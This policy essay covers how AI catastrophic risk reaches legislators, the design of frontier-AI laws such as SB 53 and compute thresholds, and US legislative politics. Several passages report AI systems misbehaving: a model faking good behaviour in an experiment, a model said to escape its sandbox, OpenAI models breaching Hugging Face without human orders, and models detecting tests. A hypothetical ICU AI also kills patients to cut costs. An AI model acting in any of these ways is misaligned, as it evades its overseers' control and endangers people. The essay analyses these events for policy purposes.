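In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to score the statements of members of Congress and found that roughly 20 took artificial general intelligence seriously. Some of them, such as Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were worried only about losing the race to China. By mid-2026, AIPN's tracker counted 40 members, about 7% of Congress, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

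AIPN is apparently the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on preparing for AGI, according to Legis1. A rising count is therefore good news for its work. CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to alert officials to catastrophic risks, cites the same count as evidence that Congress still has much more to do.

The latest figures are far higher. In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) rated 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress as taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. That is 162 of 535 members, or about 30%. Amram openly hopes for legislation in 2027. He had Claude do the first round of grading, then checked nearly all the senators himself but far fewer of the House members. His scale also differs from AIPN's, so a senator who worries about AI-designed pathogens but has never mentioned AGI could score well on it without appearing in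 AIPN's count. The rise from 7% to 30% therefore probably overstates the change, although at least some of the increase is very likely real.

Attention outside Congress is lower. CeSIA, a think tank, searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and found that fewer than 1% raised human extinction or something comparable. It had searched for exact phrases, which can miss other wordings, and a reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control more broadly. CeSIA then read those submissions and found that only about ten concerned extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A low count helps CeSIA's case that more organisations should name these risks.

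More than 200 of the same submissions, about 13%, called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, which CeSIA campaigns for. That was almost twice as many as expressed concern about loss of control. Some submitters presumably had other red lines in mind, but this also looks a lot like Kingdon's policy stream, where a solution can gather support before people agree on the problem.

Polls show a similar gap between worrying about AI and treating it as a priority. In YouGov surveys, the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and 43% said they were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, only about 1% mentioned AI. Politicians can safely ignore a worry that people mention only when pollsters ask about it. These polls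 mostly date from 2025, before the events that alarmed Congress. By mid-2026, CeSIA, which selected the polls, thought unprompted concern was rising fast from a low level.

### Whether a disaster will do the work

Some people in AI safety expect a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens governments into acting before a much larger one. Some history supports them, since many aviation rules followed crashes and nuclear regulation became stricter after the accident at Three Mile Island. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, thinks they are fooling themselves, because disasters are useless without campaigners. This theory suits Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, but it may still be correct.

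Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if it meets three conditions. People must already know that the kind of information it provides would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They must be able to recognise this quickly, and the event must point to an appropriate next step.

She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news reaches the public one hospital at a time. National media first report a power cut, another hospital blames a faulty update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation, and some are debating whether the patients should have been on life support.

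Near misses can also reassure people, as one reply to Elmore argues by quoting the essayist Gwern. An event is a "warning shot" only if people conclude from it that the danger is real, and they can just as easily conclude the opposite. If an AI system tries to do harm and fails, it looks incompetent or even funny, so the company fixes the bug and everyone decides the danger was exaggerated.

Elmore's real examples are weaker than her imaginary one. She points out that safety researchers used to say they would want to shut everything down if a model faked good behaviour. When an experiment at Anthropic found a model doing this, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. Stefan Torges objects in another reply that a research paper isn't a shock. He thinks ChatGPT was one, and it did set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. He agrees with Elmore that advocates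 have to prepare for shocks.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic than either. It considers pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. All of this was largely speculation in 2025, but two events in 2026 allow a better test.

### What officials did after Mythos and the Hugging Face breach

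In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly because its executives considered the model too powerful. Congress had paid little attention to AI since 2023 and 2024, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged nine forums and three closed briefings for all senators. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits Mythos with reviving Congress's interest.

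Officials mostly took Mythos as a warning about hacking. CeSIA's staff were meeting French ministerial advisers at the time, and found that the news helped them discuss cyberattacks but that the conversation usually didn't move on to other risks. Some advisers asked whether it was all hype. According to CeSIA, the US executive order that followed did not address biological weapons or loss of control.

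Elmore's conditions fit this outcome well. Governments already knew that hacking was dangerous, they could recognise a powerful hacking tool, and they had agencies whose job was to respond. There was also evidence of a different problem. *AI Safety Briefing*, an April leaflet for lawmakers, opens its section on why they should act now by claiming that Anthropic's newest AI had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. But few officials had done the preparation needed to understand why an escape would matter.

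The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was harder to treat as ordinary hacking, because no human hacker had ordered it. Responses over the next two months were more varied. Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management opened an investigation, and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for information. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects the proposals from both parties to a growing fear that developers were losing control of their models. The main proposals, most of them on WLRN's list, respond to different dangers.

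| Proposal | Danger it starts from | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (July) | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Independent assessments, and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend development |
| AI Kill Switch Act (23 July) | A system that its developer can't stop | A duty to maintain a way of shutting systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (announced 3 September) | Machines that humans can't control | A permanent ban, plus a pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist |
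| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced 9 September) | Agents that launch cyberattacks unnoticed | Federal guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents |
| Klobuchar's bill, with Cruz's support (no published text by mid-September) | Nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible | Tests of models together with government experts |

Loss of control was therefore on the agenda in September in a way it hadn't been after Mythos. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. His office's announcement referred to almost daily stories about companies losing control of their technology.

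It is less clear that the breach caused the surge. The breach happened in July, but Congress became very agitated only in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the mood that week.

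According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, one representative proposed a special session, another called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and House Democrats considered a select committee. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told the paper that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher. Amram hopes for another "Coxon-level media event", which he thinks might produce a law in 2027.

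The summer recess may explain some of the delay. Coxon's warning might have made less of an impression without the breach to support it, so I would not give either event all the credit.

 The breach probably supplied the evidence, and Coxon gave politicians a person and a story through which to understand it.

Some risks still got little attention. Coxon complained about a race to build self-improving systems, but none of the five proposals specifically addresses the use of AI to speed up AI research, although Sanders's broader pause would presumably stop it. The government responded in August with a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test inside the company, so a review before release could come too late to prevent a similar breach.

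Critics of emergency action can cite the same events. The policy writer Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, warns that a bias towards action locks in bad rules. A focusing event makes this more likely because it builds support for whatever remedy fits the latest accident. A kill switch is easy to explain after an AI agent has got out of control, but it may not be the most useful requirement. None of the proposals was close to becoming law when the House left to campaign.

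### Private briefings and public campaigns

Advocates who don't want to wait for the next accident can talk privately to officials or try to change what the press and voters expect of those officials. CeSIA mostly talks to officials privately, and says that 70% of its work is invisible, such as memos for a single policymaker. It advises finding out what an official is working on this month, helping with that, and raising the catastrophic risks once there is some trust. A prepared speech about the end of the world is less risky with legislators, because there are hundreds of them. In a ministry, perhaps four people matter and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can ruin the only chance.

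Which officials to approach also depends on the country's constitution. CeSIA concentrates on the executive in France because the president and a few advisers have most of the influence over AI policy. In Britain, where members of parliament can put pressure on ministers, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 140 lawmakers. CeSIA also credits a single ControlAI employee in Canada with bringing together a cross-party group of MPs and triggering parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

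Such claims are hard to check. A critic who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the successes for which it claimed partial credit. The critic added that a bad briefing could make officials unwilling to hear from any group, and that other groups can't correct a briefing they haven't seen.

An experiment by Adam Zelizer offers firmer evidence that briefings can be tested. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, which the Niskanen Center presents as an optimistic account of lawmakers, he describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare their positions on bills he had and hadn't explained to them. A position on a bill is a much better measure than a click on an email. But Zelizer was working for a caucus inside the legislature, on bills that were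 already on its agenda, and an outsider who wants to add a new subject has a harder task.

Outsiders may not get a meeting with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. A public campaign doesn't require access to officials, and its effects can survive an election that removes a friendly adviser from office, but it is slow. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the better methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

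Advocates with private access are also tempted to leave out what officials may not want to hear. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own. It objected on moral grounds, but also because officials who adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

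In September 2026, a public warning led to demand for private briefings in the Senate. The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders invited his colleagues to a closed session on the risks of AI, and the following week Schumer demanded a classified session for the whole Senate.

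## Formulating a workable policy

A senator who is convinced that developers are losing control of their models still needs a specific proposal to vote on. Someone first has to decide what the law should achieve, which policy instrument it should use, whom it should cover, who will enforce it, what counts as a breach and how officials can update it. A bad decision on any one of these can undermine the rest. For example, a duty to report accidents achieves little if the legal definition of an accident leaves out the ones people worry about.

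### The choices inside one law

California made all of these choices in SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier developers. According to AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wanted more transparency and conceded that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The instrument suits this modest goal, because developers must publish and report but do not need the state's permission to train or release a model. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, so each chooses most of its own safety rules but breaks the law if it ignores them.

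Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

The hardest choice was probably what developers should have to report. California requires them to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 apparently caused neither kind of harm. OpenAI would have had to report it only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and materially increase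 catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether that clause applied, so one of the year's most alarming incidents may have fallen outside the state's reporting requirement.

The drafters seem to have changed the casualty figure at least once. A California Assembly committee's analysis, apparently of an earlier version, puts it at 100 people. That version also required outside audits, but not until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

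People outside the government and the companies may also want to use a law. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. In North Carolina, for example, agencies must notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the document that imposes this duty expressly creates no enforceable right. SB 53 has a milder version of this gap, since members of the public can report incidents but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports.

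### What kind of fight a policy starts

The choice of instrument also affects who will oppose a bill. Perry and Uuk contrast a basic income with safety standards, which are examples of two of Lowi's four types of policy. The table gives their definitions of all four types and extends their reasoning to the fights over the other two.

| Type | What it does | AI example | Likely fight |
|---|---|---|---|
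| Regulatory | Restricts or encourages behaviour | SB 53's reporting duties | Companies, regulators and experts, mostly out of public view |
| Distributive | Spends general revenue on a particular group or project | Grants for AI safety research | Applicants compete for shares, and few people organise against the programme |
| Redistributive | Moves wealth between large parts of society | A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI | A loud national dispute between those who gain and those who pay |
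| Constituency | Changes the structure or rules of government | A new federal office for advanced AI | Departments and committees compete over who gets the powers |

The predictions depend on who notices the costs and benefits. A reporting duty falls on a few companies that can afford lobbyists, while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. Research grants benefit a small group and spread the cost widely. In 2023, the US government set aside $20 million for AI safety research, which mattered a great deal to the researchers and cost each taxpayer a few cents.

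Two California bills are a good test of Lowi's theory, and the result is mixed. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53 were both regulatory bills addressing catastrophic risks, and Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both. Dean Ball, who opposed the first and supported the second, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that journalists from Germany and Japan contacted him about SB 1047, while SB 53 caused little controversy. He had found the liability provisions in SB 1047 premature. Lowi's types are therefore better at predicting who will get involved than how hard they will fight. A regulatory bill can be as contentious as a redistributive one if it carries the threat of large damages or, presumably, if it proposes to ban superintelligence.

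Bills can also mix types. SB 53 imposed duties on companies, but it also offered something to researchers by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A drafter who expects strong opposition to a regulatory bill can add a distributive part to win allies, though this costs money and gives opponents something else to attack.

### Drawing the line by computing power

Most people agree that rules for frontier developers shouldn't apply to a student with a laptop. Lawmakers usually base the cutoff on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply.

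The European Union's AI Act sets the line at 10^25 operations. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a general-purpose model above that line is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. SB 53's line is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer of such a model has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

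Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The European rules on systemic risk apply to the model, but California's SB 53 doesn't. If the start-up's next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 requires the company to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework.

The European threshold is also more flexible. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the dangerous capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users and its access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). California's threshold is part of the definition of a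 frontier model, so officials can't exempt a model above it or add one below it.

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models exceed it, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

An invented example shows how the two trends interact. A leading developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A follower uses a tenth as much, but multiplies its compute by four each year (an assumption, though close to the average growth at the frontier since about 2010). After *t* years:

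follower's compute = 2 × 10^25 × 4^t

compute needed to match the leader's original model = 2 × 10^26 ÷ g^t

Here *g* is the yearly improvement in algorithms, and the follower has access to the latest ones.

| Year | Follower's compute | Needed to match the original model, g = 3 | Needed to match the original model, g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 8 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
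| 2 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^20 |

The follower crosses California's compute threshold after about 14 months, but it can match the leader's original model after 11 months if *g* is 3, or after five months if *g* is 60. So for three to nine months, it can train a model as capable as one that SB 53 covers without being covered itself. A company that kept its compute at 2 × 10^25 would also catch up, after two years at the slower rate, and would never cross the threshold.

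The fastest estimate probably can't hold for long. If it held until year 3, one graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second could train the leader's original model in under four months. No compute threshold would then be of much use, because inspectors can't watch every gaming computer. *The Closing Window* describes a similar case as the point at which governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

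Growing compute and improving algorithms call for opposite changes to the compute threshold. If a law is meant to cover the companies at the frontier, officials should raise the threshold as everyone's compute grows, or it will eventually cover companies that are years behind. If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. California tells its Department of Technology to keep the definition at the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues for lowering it because its concern is catastrophically dangerous models. People who disagree about the right threshold may do so because they disagree about the law's purpose.

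*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set a threshold above which they would prohibit training, and these thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute during inference, when it is answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes a duty based on this. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in its original training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). SB 53 partly closes this second gap by counting fine-tuning compute toward the total.

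### Testing the model or measuring the company

A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing. That is closer to what people care about than the amount of computation used in training. But a developer can't run the test until it has trained at least part of the model, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose.

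Many defenders of compute thresholds want to combine them with evaluations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute to decide which models to evaluate, and the evaluations to decide which rules should apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a filter and recommends a way to update it. This makes including a harmless model much less serious, because it only has to undergo some tests. It doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody has to test. The Commission's power to designate such a model could help, but only if somebody tells the Commission about it.

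In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favor regulating large developers over regulating particular models or their uses. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for this approach because what mattered was how OpenAI ran its tests, regardless of the model. A duty on the company can also cover a training method that nobody anticipated.

Deciding how to measure a company's size is difficult. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet would fall below California's revenue threshold, however powerful its model. A threshold based on research spending would cover it, but might also cover a large car maker that spends heavily on AI and poses no unusual danger. Combining spending with compute would avoid this mistake but make the law more complicated.

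In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object to compute as a proxy partly because small models can do harm in sensitive settings. They are right about a small model that wrongly denies people welfare payments. But rules about where people use AI don't help much with a model that escapes before anyone uses it. A company-based rule with a compute filter looks like the best available option for that danger.

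### From an idea to a draft

A proposal can get all of this right and still be useless to a legislator who needs a bill. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, learned this when it drafted model legislation, a complete bill that a legislator can adopt or adapt. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalls that people often asked which cabinet department would run the bill's proposed new office.

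CAIP's staff had to study how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce, already worked on AI, but it isn't a regulator, and its employees told CAIP that they didn't want to enforce safety rules. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. Green-Lowe doubts that a literature review would have revealed NIST's preferences, which his staff learned because writing the bill forced them to ask.

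Green-Lowe thinks that AI safety has at least three researchers for every advocate, and that many good ideas are therefore "orphaned", meaning that nobody is drafting them or taking them to people with the power to adopt them. In 2025, he listed eleven. One is a windfall clause, a company's promise to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. Its proposers had worked out something like tax brackets, but nobody had written the wording for a company's charter. Another is compulsory insurance for frontier developers. CAIP supported the idea but never settled how much cover a company should carry, how large the deductible could be or which harms an insurer could exclude.

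Other ideas on the list contain numbers that someone needs to check. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people. Green-Lowe suspects the figure comes from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls. A drone that kills people might well weigh 300 grams, or 500, so someone would have to find out how much such drones weigh before writing the figure into a treaty.

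Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group, so it isn't surprising that he wants more money for advocacy, but there is some support for his complaint. *Advanced AI Governance* also found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals. Some ideas, though, may have no one working on them because politicians or experts considered them and didn't like them. Green-Lowe's list doesn't separate these from neglected ideas, which are the only ones a draft would help. Even a failed draft can be useful, because it shows where the idea doesn't work. For example, CAIP only asked who would run its office once it had a bill to work on. Similarly, finding out whether any insurer would sell a policy would require writing an actual one.

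### When nobody knows the right rule

A government that doesn't know which rule it needs can still prepare to make one. *AI & Policy 1/3*, a post based mainly on British experience, recommends working on institutions whose future staff can make good decisions. The UK's Climate Change Act, for example, sets carbon targets but leaves the method open, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences. An AI regulator designed this way would have expert staff, some independence from ministers and freedom to change its approach.

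Winter and Bullock make a similar case with more urgency in *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay. It takes years to hire experts and learn to handle confidential information, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may be unable to respond. They want reporting duties, whistleblower protection, the capacity to test models before release, and definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They avoid heavier regulation for now and call the burden on companies negligible. That is believable for whistleblower protection, but less so for the mandatory government tests they also mention, which could delay a release.

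The post lists several ways its advice to reform institutions might fail, including that reformers might design the wrong institution, or one so powerful that a later government closes it. Its author also worries that they may be recommending institutional reform because it is the subject they know best. Ball objects on more basic grounds that extending ageing institutions to control advanced AI may have little value, because he expects AI to change how government works.

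His larger concern is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules shape what people build and are then hard to undo. He worries that rules written for today's companies might suppress open models, which anyone can download and modify, and so concentrate power in a few firms. He admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, but argues that nobody knows yet and that a law could settle the matter by accident.

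Ball also gives a technical example. Developers want models that can learn new skills after release. If they achieve this by letting a model take in much more text at once, existing rules might still work. But if the model changes its own internal parameters as it learns, it presents different risks. A duty to test models before release might then not be enough, because the model people use a month later would no longer be the one that passed the test.

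In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how the drafters of the AI Act repeatedly targeted the technology of the day, but developers kept moving on. He thinks SB 1047's compute thresholds would also have been poorly suited to classifying the models that came soon after it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* names the general problem of a rule whose proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. Ball expects compute thresholds, including the one in SB 53, to "age really poorly".

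He still supported SB 53. OpenAI had since released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and he concluded that serious risks might arrive sooner than he had thought. He also favours acting early when the problem is well defined. For example, mathematicians understand how quantum computers will threaten existing encryption, so governments can adopt stronger encryption now. His argument is therefore about how much officials know, and it doesn't rule out small steps such as reporting duties.

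The case for waiting also depends on governments acting quickly once the danger is clear. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written during the debate over SB 1047, Ball argued that waiting would be disastrous only if models became dangerous suddenly, nobody controlled them, and policymakers remained indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He thought this combination very unlikely. In considering whether companies might control their own models badly, he wrote mostly about catching malicious customers. The Hugging Face breach involved no malicious customer, so he missed at least one way control can fail.

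He was right that politicians wouldn't be indifferent, but by mid-September Congress still hadn't passed a law. It's too early to call his prediction wrong, since 18 months from the breach is January 2028. Anyone who relies on it should at least want the drafts and staff to be ready before then.

Making a rule easy to update reduces the risk of locking in the wrong one, but someone must have the power to change it. The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold without a new law. This is quick, but officials could bring many more companies under the rules by changing one number. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. A better threshold would still need a majority in both houses of the legislature.

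## Getting the policy adopted

In 2024, Colorado adopted one of the broadest state laws on AI, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mostly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

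Colorado had finished only half the work of legitimation, because it had formally adopted the law without enough support for it to last. Companies that still think a law is unworkable after it passes will keep trying to change it. A policy can also have support without formal adoption, as when companies agree to rules that no legislature has passed.

### Where a federal bill can die

A veto point is a place in the process where one actor can stop a proposal, and the US Congress has many. For example, a House bill requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency goes to a committee, whose chair can block it by not scheduling it. If the committee approves the bill, House leaders decide whether the full House votes on it, and it needs a majority to pass. The Senate has its own committee and leaders, and most bills there need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.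 If the two chambers pass different texts, they have to agree on one. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

That makes eight hurdles before any override or lawsuit. Suppose the bill has an 80% chance at each, and the chances are independent:

chance of becoming law = 0.8^8 ≈ 17%

An opponent who reduces one of the eight chances from 80% to 10% cuts the total to about 2%, while supporters who raise one from 80% to 100% increase the total only to 21%. The chances aren't independent, since a popular bill tends to do well everywhere, but opponents still have an advantage. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* makes the same point about the AI industry, whose access to lawmakers can be enough to block or dilute a bill even when it isn't enough to pass one.

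In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but even he couldn't promise it a vote. He thought the bill was the right approach but wasn't sure it would get any traction, Roll Call reports. Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, wanted agreement between the parties first. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, wasn't part of the negotiations and opposed a light-touch approach.

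Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most policy changes have to be attached to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the annual budget or defence bill (80,000 Hours, *The US AI policy landscape*). In November, lawmakers from both parties tried this with limits on chip exports to China. A scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's ties to China had given them a focusing event, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the defence bill. However, negotiators can drop an attached provision late in the process to save the rest of the bill.

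Advocates can also go to court instead of Congress. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge can order a halt without 60 votes in the Senate, but the groups have to show that existing law entitles them to one, which is hard to show for something as broad as a freeze on development.

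### Orders, state laws and voluntary promises

A government that can't pass a federal law has other options, each with its own weakness.

| Route | Speed | Force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Usually years | Binds companies nationwide and can override state law | Until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | Hours to weeks | Directs federal agencies, but can't override a law | Until a president revokes it |
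| State law | Months to a few years | Binds companies that operate in the state | Until the state changes it or federal law overrides it |
| Voluntary agreement | Days to months | None in law | As long as the companies choose to comply |

An emergency can speed up all of these. President Bush signed an order freezing terrorists' assets 12 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about a month later.

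On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding".

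The Accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also asks for an outside auditor to test the same controls and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The Accord goes further on audits than California's SB 53. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and an easy test.

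The administration added some deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may spend the first month without an agreed standard to audit against, but the deadlines make it easier for outsiders to see whether a company has kept its promise.

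The Accord was not the first set of voluntary promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) had announced another company's commitment to an earlier set. Voluntary promises appeal mainly because they need no votes, and companies may accept terms in a promise that they would fight in a statute. The Accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. If the six signers get used to outside audits, they will have less reason to oppose a legal requirement, and some reason to want one that covers the companies that didn't sign. But opponents of legislation can argue that the Accord has made a law unnecessary. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said in September that AI companies "can self-police".

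### Why the two sides rarely convert each other

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s to explain policy disputes that last for decades, and later worked on it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. Its basic unit is the coalition, a group of people in different organisations who share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their work to some extent. A coalition can include legislators, officials, companies, researchers and journalists.

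The framework sorts beliefs by depth. **Deep core beliefs** are about human nature and basic values, such as whether freedom matters more than security. People hardly ever change them. **Policy core beliefs** apply to a whole policy area. In AI, they include how serious the risk of losing control is, and whether governments or companies should manage it. **Secondary beliefs** are about details, such as whether a company should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. People change these much more readily, and most bargaining is about them.

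Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together and affect how its members read new evidence. Someone who trusts companies to manage AI can take the Hugging Face breach as a fault that OpenAI found and fixed, while someone who doesn't can take it as proof that companies need a regulator. Sabatier and his colleagues also describe a "devil shift", in which people in a dispute see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are. This makes an opponent's evidence easy to dismiss. A person who changes sides may also lose allies, funding or a job.

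A rough map of the American coalitions in late 2026 might look like this, although the groups in one row don't always work together.

| Coalition | Policy core belief | What it wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and companies need outside checks | Transparency, testing and audits | Anthropic, California senator Scott Wiener |
| Light regulation | Slowing American AI is a greater danger than most risks from it | One national standard with modest duties | Speaker Johnson, investor Marc Andreessen |
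| Consumer and privacy protection | Companies already harm people with AI and avoid responsibility | Strong rights and strong state laws | EPIC, Public Citizen |
| Prohibition | Nobody should build machines that humans can't control | A ban or a pause | Senator Bernie Sanders |

The framework helps explain some odd alliances. Anthropic and Andreessen spend money against each other, but both want to build advanced AI. Sanders agrees with Anthropic that the danger is serious but disagrees that the company should be building the technology. Sanders and Anthropic might support the same testing requirement, then disagree once someone proposes a pause.

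The light-regulation coalition also has arguments that don't depend on dismissing the risk. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, made two at a debate on 1 December, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He complained about state laws that require age checks while restricting the data a company needs to perform them, and he warned that differing state rules would hurt small businesses most. The warning is a good argument for consistent rules, though it doesn't settle how strict they should be. It also applies less to laws like SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on very large developers.

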